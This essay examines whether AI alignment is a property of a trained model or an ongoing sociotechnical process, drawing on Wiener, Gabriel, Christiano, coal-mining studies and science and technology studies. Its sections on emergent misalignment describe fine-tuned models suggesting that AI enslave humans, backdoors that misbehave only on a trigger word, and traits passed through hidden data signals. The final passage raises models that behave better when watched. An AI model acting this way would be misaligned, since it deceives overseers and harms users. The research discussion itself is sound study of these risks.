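# AI Alignment as a Continuing Social and Technical Process

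## What it means to call alignment a process

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and the term also refers to the state this effort aims for. Researchers, companies and governments don't always mean the same thing by it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, notes that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. People also disagree about what sort of thing alignment is. It might be a property of a trained machine, as strength is a property of a steel beam, or it might be more like the safety of a road, which depends on the drivers, signs and repair crews as well as the tarmac. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing what a modern AI product consists of.

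### From model to deployed system

Most of the systems at issue rest on a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network predicts what comes next in an immense body of text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but has no consistent way of responding. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. From here on, "model" means the trained network, including its weights.

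Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on chosen examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and the training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer and penalises the kinds they reject. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Politeness, refusals and the habit of following instructions come largely from this stage, as does most of what engineers mean when they say they have aligned a model.

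Companies seldom put a bare model in front of the public. They add a system prompt, a block of standing text that the software places ahead of the user's words in every conversation, and which sets out a role, a tone and some prohibitions. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, and the behaviour changes at once while the weights stay exactly as they were. The system prompt is one part of the scaffold, meaning everything wrapped around a model in use: prompt, memory of earlier conversations, retrieval of documents, tools such as a web browser, settings and interface. (Some authors keep "scaffolding" for the tools and code that let a model plan and act by itself. The wider sense is more useful here.)

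An AI product differs from the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. Below, "deployed system" has a broader meaning that covers the model, its scaffold, and the people who use or oversee them. All of these change after release. Developers collect feedback, revise the software around the model, and often fine-tune the model again.

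### Aligned with what?

People worried about alignment before today's AI systems existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, stated the concern in a form that later writers quote. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that people who rely on automatic machinery should be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they truly want. His examples were the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because his broom will not stop carrying water, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

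Wiener's warning about purpose concerned machinery that we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to gather the data in time. People who cite the warning often leave out this condition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), for instance, quotes only the words about purpose. Wiener added that the power to change a machine's course is of little use without information about when to use it. We can therefore address the danger he described either by getting the purpose right beforehand or by keeping the ability to notice when we need to interfere and to do so. Much of the present dispute is about how far we can trust each remedy.

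The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016. The best-known account of what alignment might aim at is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020). It divides the problem into a technical question, how to reliably get values or principles into a machine, and a normative question, which ones to choose. Gabriel lists six possible answers to the normative question and finds problems with each.

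| Target | The system does what… | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or malicious |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and learn to want less when they have little |
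| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the observed preferences, and informed people can still want to do harm |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | What benefits one person may wrong another |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about values, and about who may choose them |

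Gabriel prefers the last target, values, because principles can combine the other targets and set limits on them. Gabriel sees the task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which does not require first discovering the true moral theory. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) adopts the same list and also chooses values.

All six entries address what AI should be aligned with. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) treat alignment as a relation between two things, which raises a second question of what we are trying to align. People can agree entirely on the first question and still disagree on the second. Some researchers, the paper finds, want to align a model's measurable behaviour on its tasks. Others want to align the goals of a future, far more capable system, which must not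 seize control. A third group wants to align AI in its realistic setting, including social relations, and rejects the assumption that the thing to align is a technical artefact.

### Two views, and three strengths of the second

On the property view, alignment is a fact about a trained AI system, which developers can in principle establish before release. On the process view, developers, users, institutions and models maintain or lose alignment through their continuing relations with one another.

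The first is the usual way of talking. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a "propensity" of a model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe this kind of propensity in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They write that when we ask whether an AI is compassionate, we are asking about a standing disposition, meaning what it would do across many circumstances, including ones that never arise.

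People who hold either view can call alignment a "process". A common definition, which the Singapore document repeats, calls alignment "the process of ensuring" that an AI's goals and behaviour match what its creators intended. A process of this kind can finish, as building a bridge does, so anyone who holds the property view can accept the wording.

People who mean more than this by calling alignment a process mean at least three different things. The categories below and their names are this reference's own, and the cited authors do not classify themselves this way.

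The **maintenance thesis** is the weakest. On this view, a model may be aligned, but people must check its alignment and restore it as conditions change. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this thesis by listing continual adaptation among its design principles. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the thesis is hardly a dissident view.

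The **relational thesis** goes further. Alignment is a relation between behaviour and a setting, so that a model alone is neither aligned nor misaligned. The clearest case for it comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, who imagine two clinics that use the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The second wraps the model in a scaffold that makes it ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical and the conduct differs, in a way that matters to the patient. They write this as

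B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the deployed behaviour, M the model's weights, S the scaffold and C the context: who the users are, what the task is, who oversees it. Knowing M does not fix B unless one also fixes S and C, or has reason to think them irrelevant.

The formula supports the relational thesis less firmly than it seems to. When M is held constant, the formula becomes a rule that pairs every scaffold and context with a behaviour. That whole rule is a fact about the weights, and it closely resembles the standing disposition that Gabriel and Ghazavi describe. Whether the clinics show that a model alone has no alignment depends on whether "aligned" describes the rule or the behaviour it gives in one scaffold and context. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model-level properties are real and measurable, and claim only that such measurements cannot by themselves support a conclusion about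 a deployment. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a study based on participatory workshops, favours the relational reading more strongly. Its organisers ask people to reimagine alignment as a configuration of roles, relationships and qualities of interaction between users and AI systems.

The **constitutive thesis** is the strongest. It holds that legitimate institutions and accountable developers are part of alignment itself, as well as a means to it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) puts it in nearly these terms, calling governance "not an external constraint on alignment but its primary medium". On this account, an AI system's objectives take effect through economic incentives, regulation and social hierarchy as well as code, so the first task is to settle which humans and which values count, and what procedures people will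 use to keep negotiating them.

### One assistant, four dates

A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. A city's housing office runs an assistant that advises tenants. An outside developer supplies the model, and the office writes the system prompt.

In January the office tests the assistant on several hundred questions. It passes, because its answers are accurate and it refers anyone facing eviction to a lawyer. On the maintenance thesis, the assistant is aligned, as far as anyone can tell, but that finding holds only as of January. On the relational thesis, the finding applies to this model, under this prompt, answering tenants, and nobody may extend it to the model alone. Someone who holds the constitutive thesis also asks who chose the questions, whether tenants had any say in what counts as a good answer, and who is accountable to them if they lose a home because of bad advice.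 On this thesis, if nobody is accountable, the assistant is not yet aligned, even if its advice is good.

In March the office adds a line to the prompt limiting replies to eighty words, because it wants shorter conversations. Half the replies now leave out the lawyer. Under the maintenance thesis, the office should test again, find the fault and restore the old prompt. But the model did not change, so it is unclear what the assistant lost. Perhaps the model always had a weakness that January's questions missed, in which case the property view still holds. Or perhaps the deployed system lost its alignment while the model kept its own. Anyone who accepts the second explanation and adds that only deployed systems can be aligned has moved from the maintenance thesis to the relational thesis. On that view there is no puzzle, because one relation ended in March and a new, bad one began. Under the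 constitutive thesis, the edit itself counts against the office if the office changed public advice without telling anyone, even if every reply had stayed as good as before.

In June, letting agents discover that the assistant will read rental applications, and they start using it to rank applicants by the risk of unpaid rent. Nobody tested the assistant for this use, so under the maintenance thesis it needs a test and probably a block. Under the relational thesis, the assistant can now be aligned in one conversation and misaligned in the next, and there is no answer to whether it is aligned overall. Under the constitutive thesis, the focus is on the applicants, who are not users, never see the exchange and have nowhere to complain. Gabriel and Ghazavi also worry about such people, but don't make them part of a definition. They observe that most technical discussion is about one person with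 one agent, and leaves out the alignment of AI with a range of different voices.

In September a new law lengthens the notice that landlords must give and bans the automated ranking of applicants, but the assistant keeps quoting the old notice period. Under the maintenance thesis, the office needs to update the documents that the assistant retrieves and stop the ranking. Whether the outdated figure is a failure of *alignment* depends on the target. Intent alignment asks only that a system try to do what its operator wants, so an assistant that tries to help and gets the figure wrong has made a mistake but is still aligned. The relational thesis counts the law as part of the setting, so alignment can fail overnight even though nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the users. Großmann gives a parallel case in which an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The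 help is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. Großmann also argues that a system should be judged by a target fixed in advance, so the September law does not show that the assistant was misaligned in January. Under the constitutive thesis, if an elected legislature passed the law and it gives rejected applicants a right of complaint, then the law supplies part of what was missing in January, even though the assistant's answers got worse in September.

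Someone who holds the property view can say that the model was aligned on all four dates or on none of them, since its weights never changed. They can attribute any differences between the dates to careless prompting, misuse and stale information.

### Holding one without the others

Someone can accept the maintenance thesis alone. An engineer may think that alignment depends entirely on what training put into the weights, and still want fresh tests after each update because updates change the weights and tests miss things. The relational thesis does not imply a need for repeated testing. If a factory seals an assistant into a single machine with one prompt, one task and a trained crew, alignment may be a relation to that setting, and a single check may be enough for as long as the setting lasts. The relational thesis does not guarantee legitimacy either, because a censor's assistant can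 fit the censor's office perfectly.

The constitutive thesis is harder to separate from the relational thesis. If institutions are part of what alignment is, then a model's weights alone cannot determine whether it is aligned, and the relational thesis has the same implication. But one could accept this for a different reason, holding that a model's disposition to behave well is the same in every setting and that alignment also requires a legitimate choice of the values behind it. One could even hold that a fair assembly might make that choice once and for all, so that alignment would need no maintenance.

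People often treat an argument about one of these positions as if it applied to another. Großmann concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge, which no one can settle for good by verifying a property of a model. If that is right, it is a strong reason for upkeep, but it does not support the relational thesis, because a model may have a property that nobody can certify. Objections are misapplied in the same way. A critic points out that a perfectly accountable company could still release a model with dangerous aims. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks good institutions suffice for alignment, but it does not refute the constitutive thesis, which makes them only a part of alignment. It also gives the housing office no reason to skip its test in March.

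## The case for treating alignment as a property of the trained system

The clearest short statement of the property view is in Paul Christiano's blog post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now call this intent alignment. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about the risks of AI, Christiano called it a "property" of the AI.

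Christiano compares the aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. This assistant can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or buy apples when H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts buying the apples as aligned. Knowing more about H would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. Because the assistant is trying to do what H wants, it should ask which fruit to buy if the choice matters enough to H to justify the interruption, though it can misjudge that too.

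Most of the definition's omissions are deliberate. It does not cover competence or the choice of values, since Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. It also puts no condition on H. H can be a clerk, a company or a dictator, and a system that tries to do what the dictator wants is aligned with the dictator. Christiano also excludes precautions such as locking an AI in a secure box, because they manage a difference between the AI's preferences and the operator's rather than prevent it.

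He narrowed the definition because he thought the other problems were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. People who work on an AI's motives need a name for that work that does not also cover "solving philosophy", and some of them fear that a wider definition would hide the technical problem.

Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise". A system's training objective does not by itself reveal its motives. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people are not trying to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even harder to define. Suppose a system studies H's behaviour using a badly mistaken theory of how people choose, and ends up pursuing something H would hate. It may be trying to do what H wants and failing, or it may be pursuing something else altogether, and its behaviour may look the same in both cases.

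### A trait that need not show

According to the argument from dispositions, alignment is what philosophers call a disposition, a trait defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Solubility is another example. A lump of sugar in a dry tin is soluble because its chemical structure would make it dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it there. This gives the property view an answer to the case of the two clinics, which got different conduct from the same model. A disposition can produce different behavior in different settings, so the difference between the clinics does not show that alignment belongs to the setting rather than the model.

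A disposition can also be present while something blocks it. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if it survives a fall. Similarly, a filter may catch every harmful answer a model produces, while the model keeps its tendency to produce them. Someone who looks only at the deployed system's behaviour will miss this tendency until the filter fails.

The argument has a condition. Sugar dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil, and it won't dissolve in water that already holds all the sugar it can. We can say "soluble" and stop there only because everyone knows which liquid we mean. No such understanding stands behind "aligned". In the notation used for the clinics, where behaviour is f(M, S, C) for a model M, a scaffold S and a context C, a claim about a property needs one more item, the range R of settings that it covers:

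M is aligned over R if f(M, S, C) is acceptable for every pair (S, C) in R.

Probably no model qualifies if R includes every prompt that a determined attacker could write. Many models might qualify if R contains a single clinic, but the claim would then cover only that clinic. Requiring a model to succeed in every setting is also strict. A looser version would allow failures in a small share of settings, and someone would then have to decide how much a rare but disastrous setting should count against a thousand ordinary ones.

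People therefore have to choose R, but this is only a small concession to the relational thesis. We also have to choose a liquid before we can ask whether sugar dissolves in it, and we still don't get to decide the answer.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The property view is coherent, but it is useful only if models have traits that persist across settings. If a model's conduct in one setting didn't help predict its conduct in another, the function f would be a long list of unrelated entries, and "aligned" would be a poor summary of it.

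The best-known evidence that they do comes from work on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first released in February 2025. ("Emergent" here means unexpected behaviour that appears only in sufficiently large or able models.) The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer in the training data consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no comment pointing it out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks that the researchers had held back.

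The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and screened out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the more recent GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

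The controls matter more to the argument than the headline rates. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. In a third comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for the flaws, for instance for teaching purposes, and the broad misalignment again did not appear. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. If they are right, the trait that generalized is roughly the kind Christiano meant to name, although their evidence is indirect.

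These experiments changed only the weights and kept the questions and prompt fixed, whereas the clinics kept the model fixed and varied the scaffold. Behaviour depends on both the weights and the scaffold, so neither comparison refutes the other. But a single change to the weights altered behaviour on many unrelated questions, and it is simpler to describe this as one change in the model than as a separate broken relation for every question.

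The setting still made a difference. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for them as Python code or JSON, a data format, which made the questions more like the training data. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who never typed the trigger would see nothing wrong. Someone who holds the property view will say that the model was disposed to misbehave all along, just as salt is soluble before it touches water.

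Other results point to something inside the network. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the rate of misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then steered the damaged model by pushing its internal activity, as it wrote, in a direction associated with honesty that they had extracted from the undamaged model. The rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model misaligned by training on insecure code produced sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted any sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

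It is less certain how common emergent misalignment is and how deep it goes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 per cent for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data, across 168 prompts outside the training topic. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. In that study, models mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases, with a loss of less than 10 per cent of task performance. Betley and colleagues, who followed the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had doubted that early stopping would work. The two studies used different models and measures, and the disagreement is unresolved.

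*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) poses a more awkward problem for the property view. A handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers found that much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When they evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They conclude that some apparent misalignment may reflect surface features of the training data and evaluation choices. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could predict part of the unevenness from the models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, so the pattern is not just noise.

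On this evidence, models have traits that carry across settings, but they have them to varying degrees. A trait that shows up 20 per cent of the time on eight chosen questions is far less dependable than the solubility of sugar.

### Verdicts on named models

Developers already publish the kind of judgement that the property view calls for. When they release a model, they usually issue a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and classes the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Both judgements are about a named version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was published in July and uses language even closer to the property view, reporting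 "no new concerning alignment properties".

Some tests try to assess the model separately from the safeguards around it. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A test with those safeguards in place might have hidden this. For alignment more generally, the company relies on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far but acknowledges that the testing has limits.

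Yet a "low risk" rating does not mean that a model is aligned. The September rating rests on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. The *Risk Report* argues partly about the models themselves, for instance that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that depends on context, which it treats separately, it argues partly that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A model with a bad trait could therefore be rated "low" if the safeguards around it were good enough. The name on a system card can also refer to more than the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, are one model with two levels of safeguards.

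Outside evaluations of a model don't necessarily assess whether it is aligned. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release. It studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it states that its summary does not attempt to assess whether the model "has or does not have particular alignment properties".

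### A halt until the problem is solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, draws a far more drastic conclusion from a similar picture. MIRI says it was the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. It now thinks the only sensible answer to the danger of extinction is to halt all AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem. In a statement published on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said the institute hopes alignment is "solvable in principle", perhaps after several generations of research, but that time seems to be running short.

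Großmann reads MIRI's demand as a sign that MIRI thinks people can solve alignment once and for all and then safely resume development. The wording allows this reading but does not require it. Solving alignment might mean learning how to build systems that are reliably aligned, and people who had learned this could still inspect each new system. But MIRI's position does require that people can at some point justifiably say that a system is safe to build.

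*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) explains why MIRI's researchers think that point is far off. Training automatically sets as many as trillions of weights, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give a system a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. The researchers worry most about failures in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. They therefore propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and to monitor those that use more than 10²².

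Some people who regard alignment as a technical problem are more optimistic. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that the problem is easier than expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replies in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode", since models are not yet truly superhuman. They disagree about how hard it is to give a model the right dispositions and how many attempts there will be, but both views are compatible with the idea that a model can have those dispositions.

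### What the view must prove

Defenders of the property view must first show that people can identify the trait. For sugar, we have both the test and the chemistry, and each supports the other. For models, the tests are rough, and any equivalent of the chemistry is even less developed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual measurements of emergent misalignment vary with the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways. Two models with the same score may therefore not share a trait, and the word "aligned" may cover several traits rather than one.

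Defenders of the property view also have to show that the trait persists in the settings that matter, and passing tests is evidence of this only to the extent that the tests match actual use. Großmann, who rejects general guarantees, allows that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Defenders have to show that alignment holds under broader conditions, and specify those conditions before problems appear. In the case of the housing office's assistant, if the conditions set in January included ordinary changes to the prompt, then the March replies that left out the lawyer count against the model, and a good enough test should have caught the fault. If the conditions covered only January's prompt, those replies don't count against the model, but its earlier results were no reason to trust the assistant after the prompt was edited.

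## Origins in sociotechnical systems theory and science and technology studies

The process view begins with the people and working arrangements around a machine, an approach its advocates inherited from two older bodies of research. Sociotechnical systems theory grew out of research in the British coal industry after the Second World War on how work groups and equipment fit together. Scholars in science and technology studies examine how societies and their machines shape each other.

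### Machines and crews in the coal mines

In 1949, productivity in Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence averaged 20 per cent, as Eric Trist recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, wrote the founding paper of sociotechnical systems theory, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951).

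Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole job of getting coal and largely ran themselves. The longwall method brought in cutting machines and conveyors, put many more men on one long coal face, and spread the work over a cycle of three shifts. The first shift undercut the coal so that it could come loose, the second shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels. Each man had a single task and depended on men from other shifts whom he seldom worked beside. Supervisors took over the coordination that the groups had done themselves, and Trist describes their control as coercive.

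Bamforth found an alternative when he revisited the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. In a new seam, miners had revived the self-managing group with modern equipment. They exchanged roles and shifts and needed little supervision. They also had few accidents, low absence and high output. So the equipment had not determined how the men organised themselves. The regional coal board feared that the example would shift power towards the miners, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the new seam in the 1951 paper.

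Engineers at the time designed the organisation around what the equipment seemed to require. If the workers suffered, managers tried to compensate with better conditions and friendlier relations but left the jobs unchanged. Trist and Bamforth wanted designers to create "a social and a technological whole" (quoted in Guest, Knox and Warhurst, 2022, *Humanizing work in the digital age*). Later writers call this joint optimisation, which means looking for the best match between crew and equipment instead of perfecting one and making the other adapt.

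The 1951 study relied on observation and interviews, so it could not measure how much harm the mismatch did. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, gives better figures from a later study in Durham. It compares two longwall faces in the same seam that used the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one group, rotated through tasks and shifts, and shared their pay equally.

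| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

On the conventional face, a quarter of the men's time went on extra work that one group had made for another. Management paid the cuttermen by the yard, so they didn't bother about coal they left for others to dig out. The men who inherited the extra work got paid for it and had little reason to object. Every group could do well by its own measure while the face as a whole fell behind. (Nancy Leveson's much later model of accidents also starts from the way parts interact.)

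The comparison does not adjust the 67 per cent figure for poorer haulage on the conventional face, although Trist and colleagues attribute some of the haulage trouble to the way the work was organised. It also cannot separate the effects of pay and rotation, because the two faces differed in both.

Albert Cherns turned the tradition's lessons into rules in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). The best known is minimal critical specification, which requires a designer to work out what is essential to a job and specify nothing more. At a coal face, management might set the output and the safety rules and let the crew decide who cuts and who shovels, since the crew will meet conditions that no designer foresaw. Cherns also held that a design is never complete, because people discover what needs changing only once they use it.

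That is close to the maintenance thesis, and a case from the tradition itself supports it. In the 1950s a large Indian textile company introduced group working in four weaving mills. Guest and colleagues describe a 1970 follow-up that found the practice intact in the first mill, weakened in two and gone from the fourth. Trist attributes the decline to lapses in training and the arrival of managers who knew little about how the scheme had started, so the arrangement could decay without anyone making the machinery worse.

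### Whose purposes a machine serves

Science and technology studies raised questions about power that the mining research had touched on only when managers blocked it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways in which a technology can be political. Its design may settle a conflict of interests, even if nobody planned that result. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. Only large farms could afford to use it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. (He also argued that Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and black visitors. Later scholars dispute the evidence for this more famous example.)

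Winner argued that other technologies require a certain kind of authority no matter who owns them. An atomic bomb, for example, is so dangerous that even a democracy has to keep it under a strict chain of command.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined how users influence machines. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as an exciting way to show off, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists saw no need for it until it started winning races. The groups could then agree on the tyre because it also made bicycles fast. Pinch and Bijker call this settlement "closure". After closure, people easily forget that the design could have turned out differently, and changing it may be hard. That difficulty is one half of what David Collingridge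 described as a dilemma of controlling technology.

Users have even more freedom to decide what a language model is for than they had with the bicycle. The letting agents who used the city's housing assistant to rank applicants gave it a purpose that neither the developer nor the housing office had chosen. This supports the relational thesis, since users partly determine what counts as good behaviour. But the bicycle also shows a limit to that thesis, because riders disagreed about what it was for, but the strength of its wheels did not depend on their opinions.

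### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Andrew Selbst and colleagues, 2019) brought these ideas to machine learning. Engineers abstract by drawing a boundary around a system, studying its inputs and outputs, and ignoring the rest. The paper names five ways this misleads them, which it calls the framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism traps. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) recommends going through the traps in reverse order, as questions to ask about a project.

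Solutionism is the belief that technology alone can solve a social or political problem. For example, if tenants are losing their homes because too few lawyers take eviction cases, a fluent AI assistant will only send more people to law offices that are already full.

The ripple effect trap is a failure to see how a tool changes the behaviour of people around it. Landlords might learn that tenants paste eviction notices into the assistant, and start wording the notices so that the assistant treats them as routine. The assistant would still pass the old test even though the notices it has to read had changed.

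People fall into the formalism trap when they rely on a mathematical measure that leaves out something important. The reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback is one such measure. Raters may like a warm, confident reply about a rent dispute, but their score won't show whether the tenant had any chance to challenge the advice, even though people often judge fairness by the procedure, as Andrus and colleagues point out.

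Another mistake is portability, which means moving a solution to a setting it doesn't suit. A developer may sensibly train a chatbot for the general public to answer legal questions by recommending professional advice. In the housing office, the tenant has already come to the professionals, and the assistant refers them back to the people they came to for help.

The framing trap is a failure to include the whole system that matters. The housing office tests only the assistant's replies, so it counts a referral to a lawyer as a success even though nobody checks whether the lawyer answers the phone.

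These mistakes overlap, and most of them begin with drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Recognizing this is easier than deciding how much to include. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always depend on abstraction, and want engineers to explain and defend their choice of boundary to the people it affects. That is good advice, but the housing office could follow it and still not know whether it had included enough.

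### From fairness to AI safety

Andrus and colleagues extend the argument to three research fields, each of which, they say, formed around a particular danger. Fairness researchers worry about inequality, researchers on robots that work around people worry about accidents, and AI safety researchers worry about extinction. Each field then developed mathematical tools suited to the danger it focused on. In AI safety, much of the formal work on alignment borrows ideas from economics, such as the perfectly rational agent.

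Andrus and colleagues object that these tools take the problem as given. For instance, researchers model the effect of self-driving cars on traffic but seldom ask whether such cars should dominate transport. Andrus and colleagues would rather treat AI as "a process of elaborating normative commitments", in which each technical choice reflects a view about what matters and opens new questions. They propose that graduate students train in something like a legal or medical clinic, where they would have long contact with the people a system will serve. Their paper is a comparative history, and it offers no evidence that engineers trained this way would build safer systems.

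*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, begins with the vagueness of words like "safe". "Heap" is vague in the same way, since nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make one. Philosophers explain vagueness in different ways, and the paper connects these explanations to different design problems. There may be an exact boundary that we haven't discovered, in which case developers need to do more research. People may not have settled on how to use the word, in which case they need to agree on a usage. Or the options may be good in ways that no single scale can compare, in which case somebody has to choose and take responsibility for the choice.

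A developer who always assumes that "safe" has a hidden boundary will keep measuring when they need to consult people. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz conclude that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness of "safe", and that deliberation should be a goal of AI safety as well as a means to it. This comes close to the constitutive thesis. But vague words still have clear cases. A million grains of sand piled together are a heap, and a model that deceives its operators in order to take control from them is unsafe by any ordinary standard. The argument from vagueness therefore applies more to disputes over what counts as good housing advice than to the catastrophe that MIRI fears.

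### Machines that may have aims

Miners could learn a coal cutter's faults by working with it, because it ran no better when an inspector was watching, but an AI model might behave better when observed. Betley and colleagues' models with a hidden trigger could have seemed safe in ordinary use. A model that had its own aims and could recognise a test would be a worse problem, because the crew's experience, which joint design relies on, could then mislead them.

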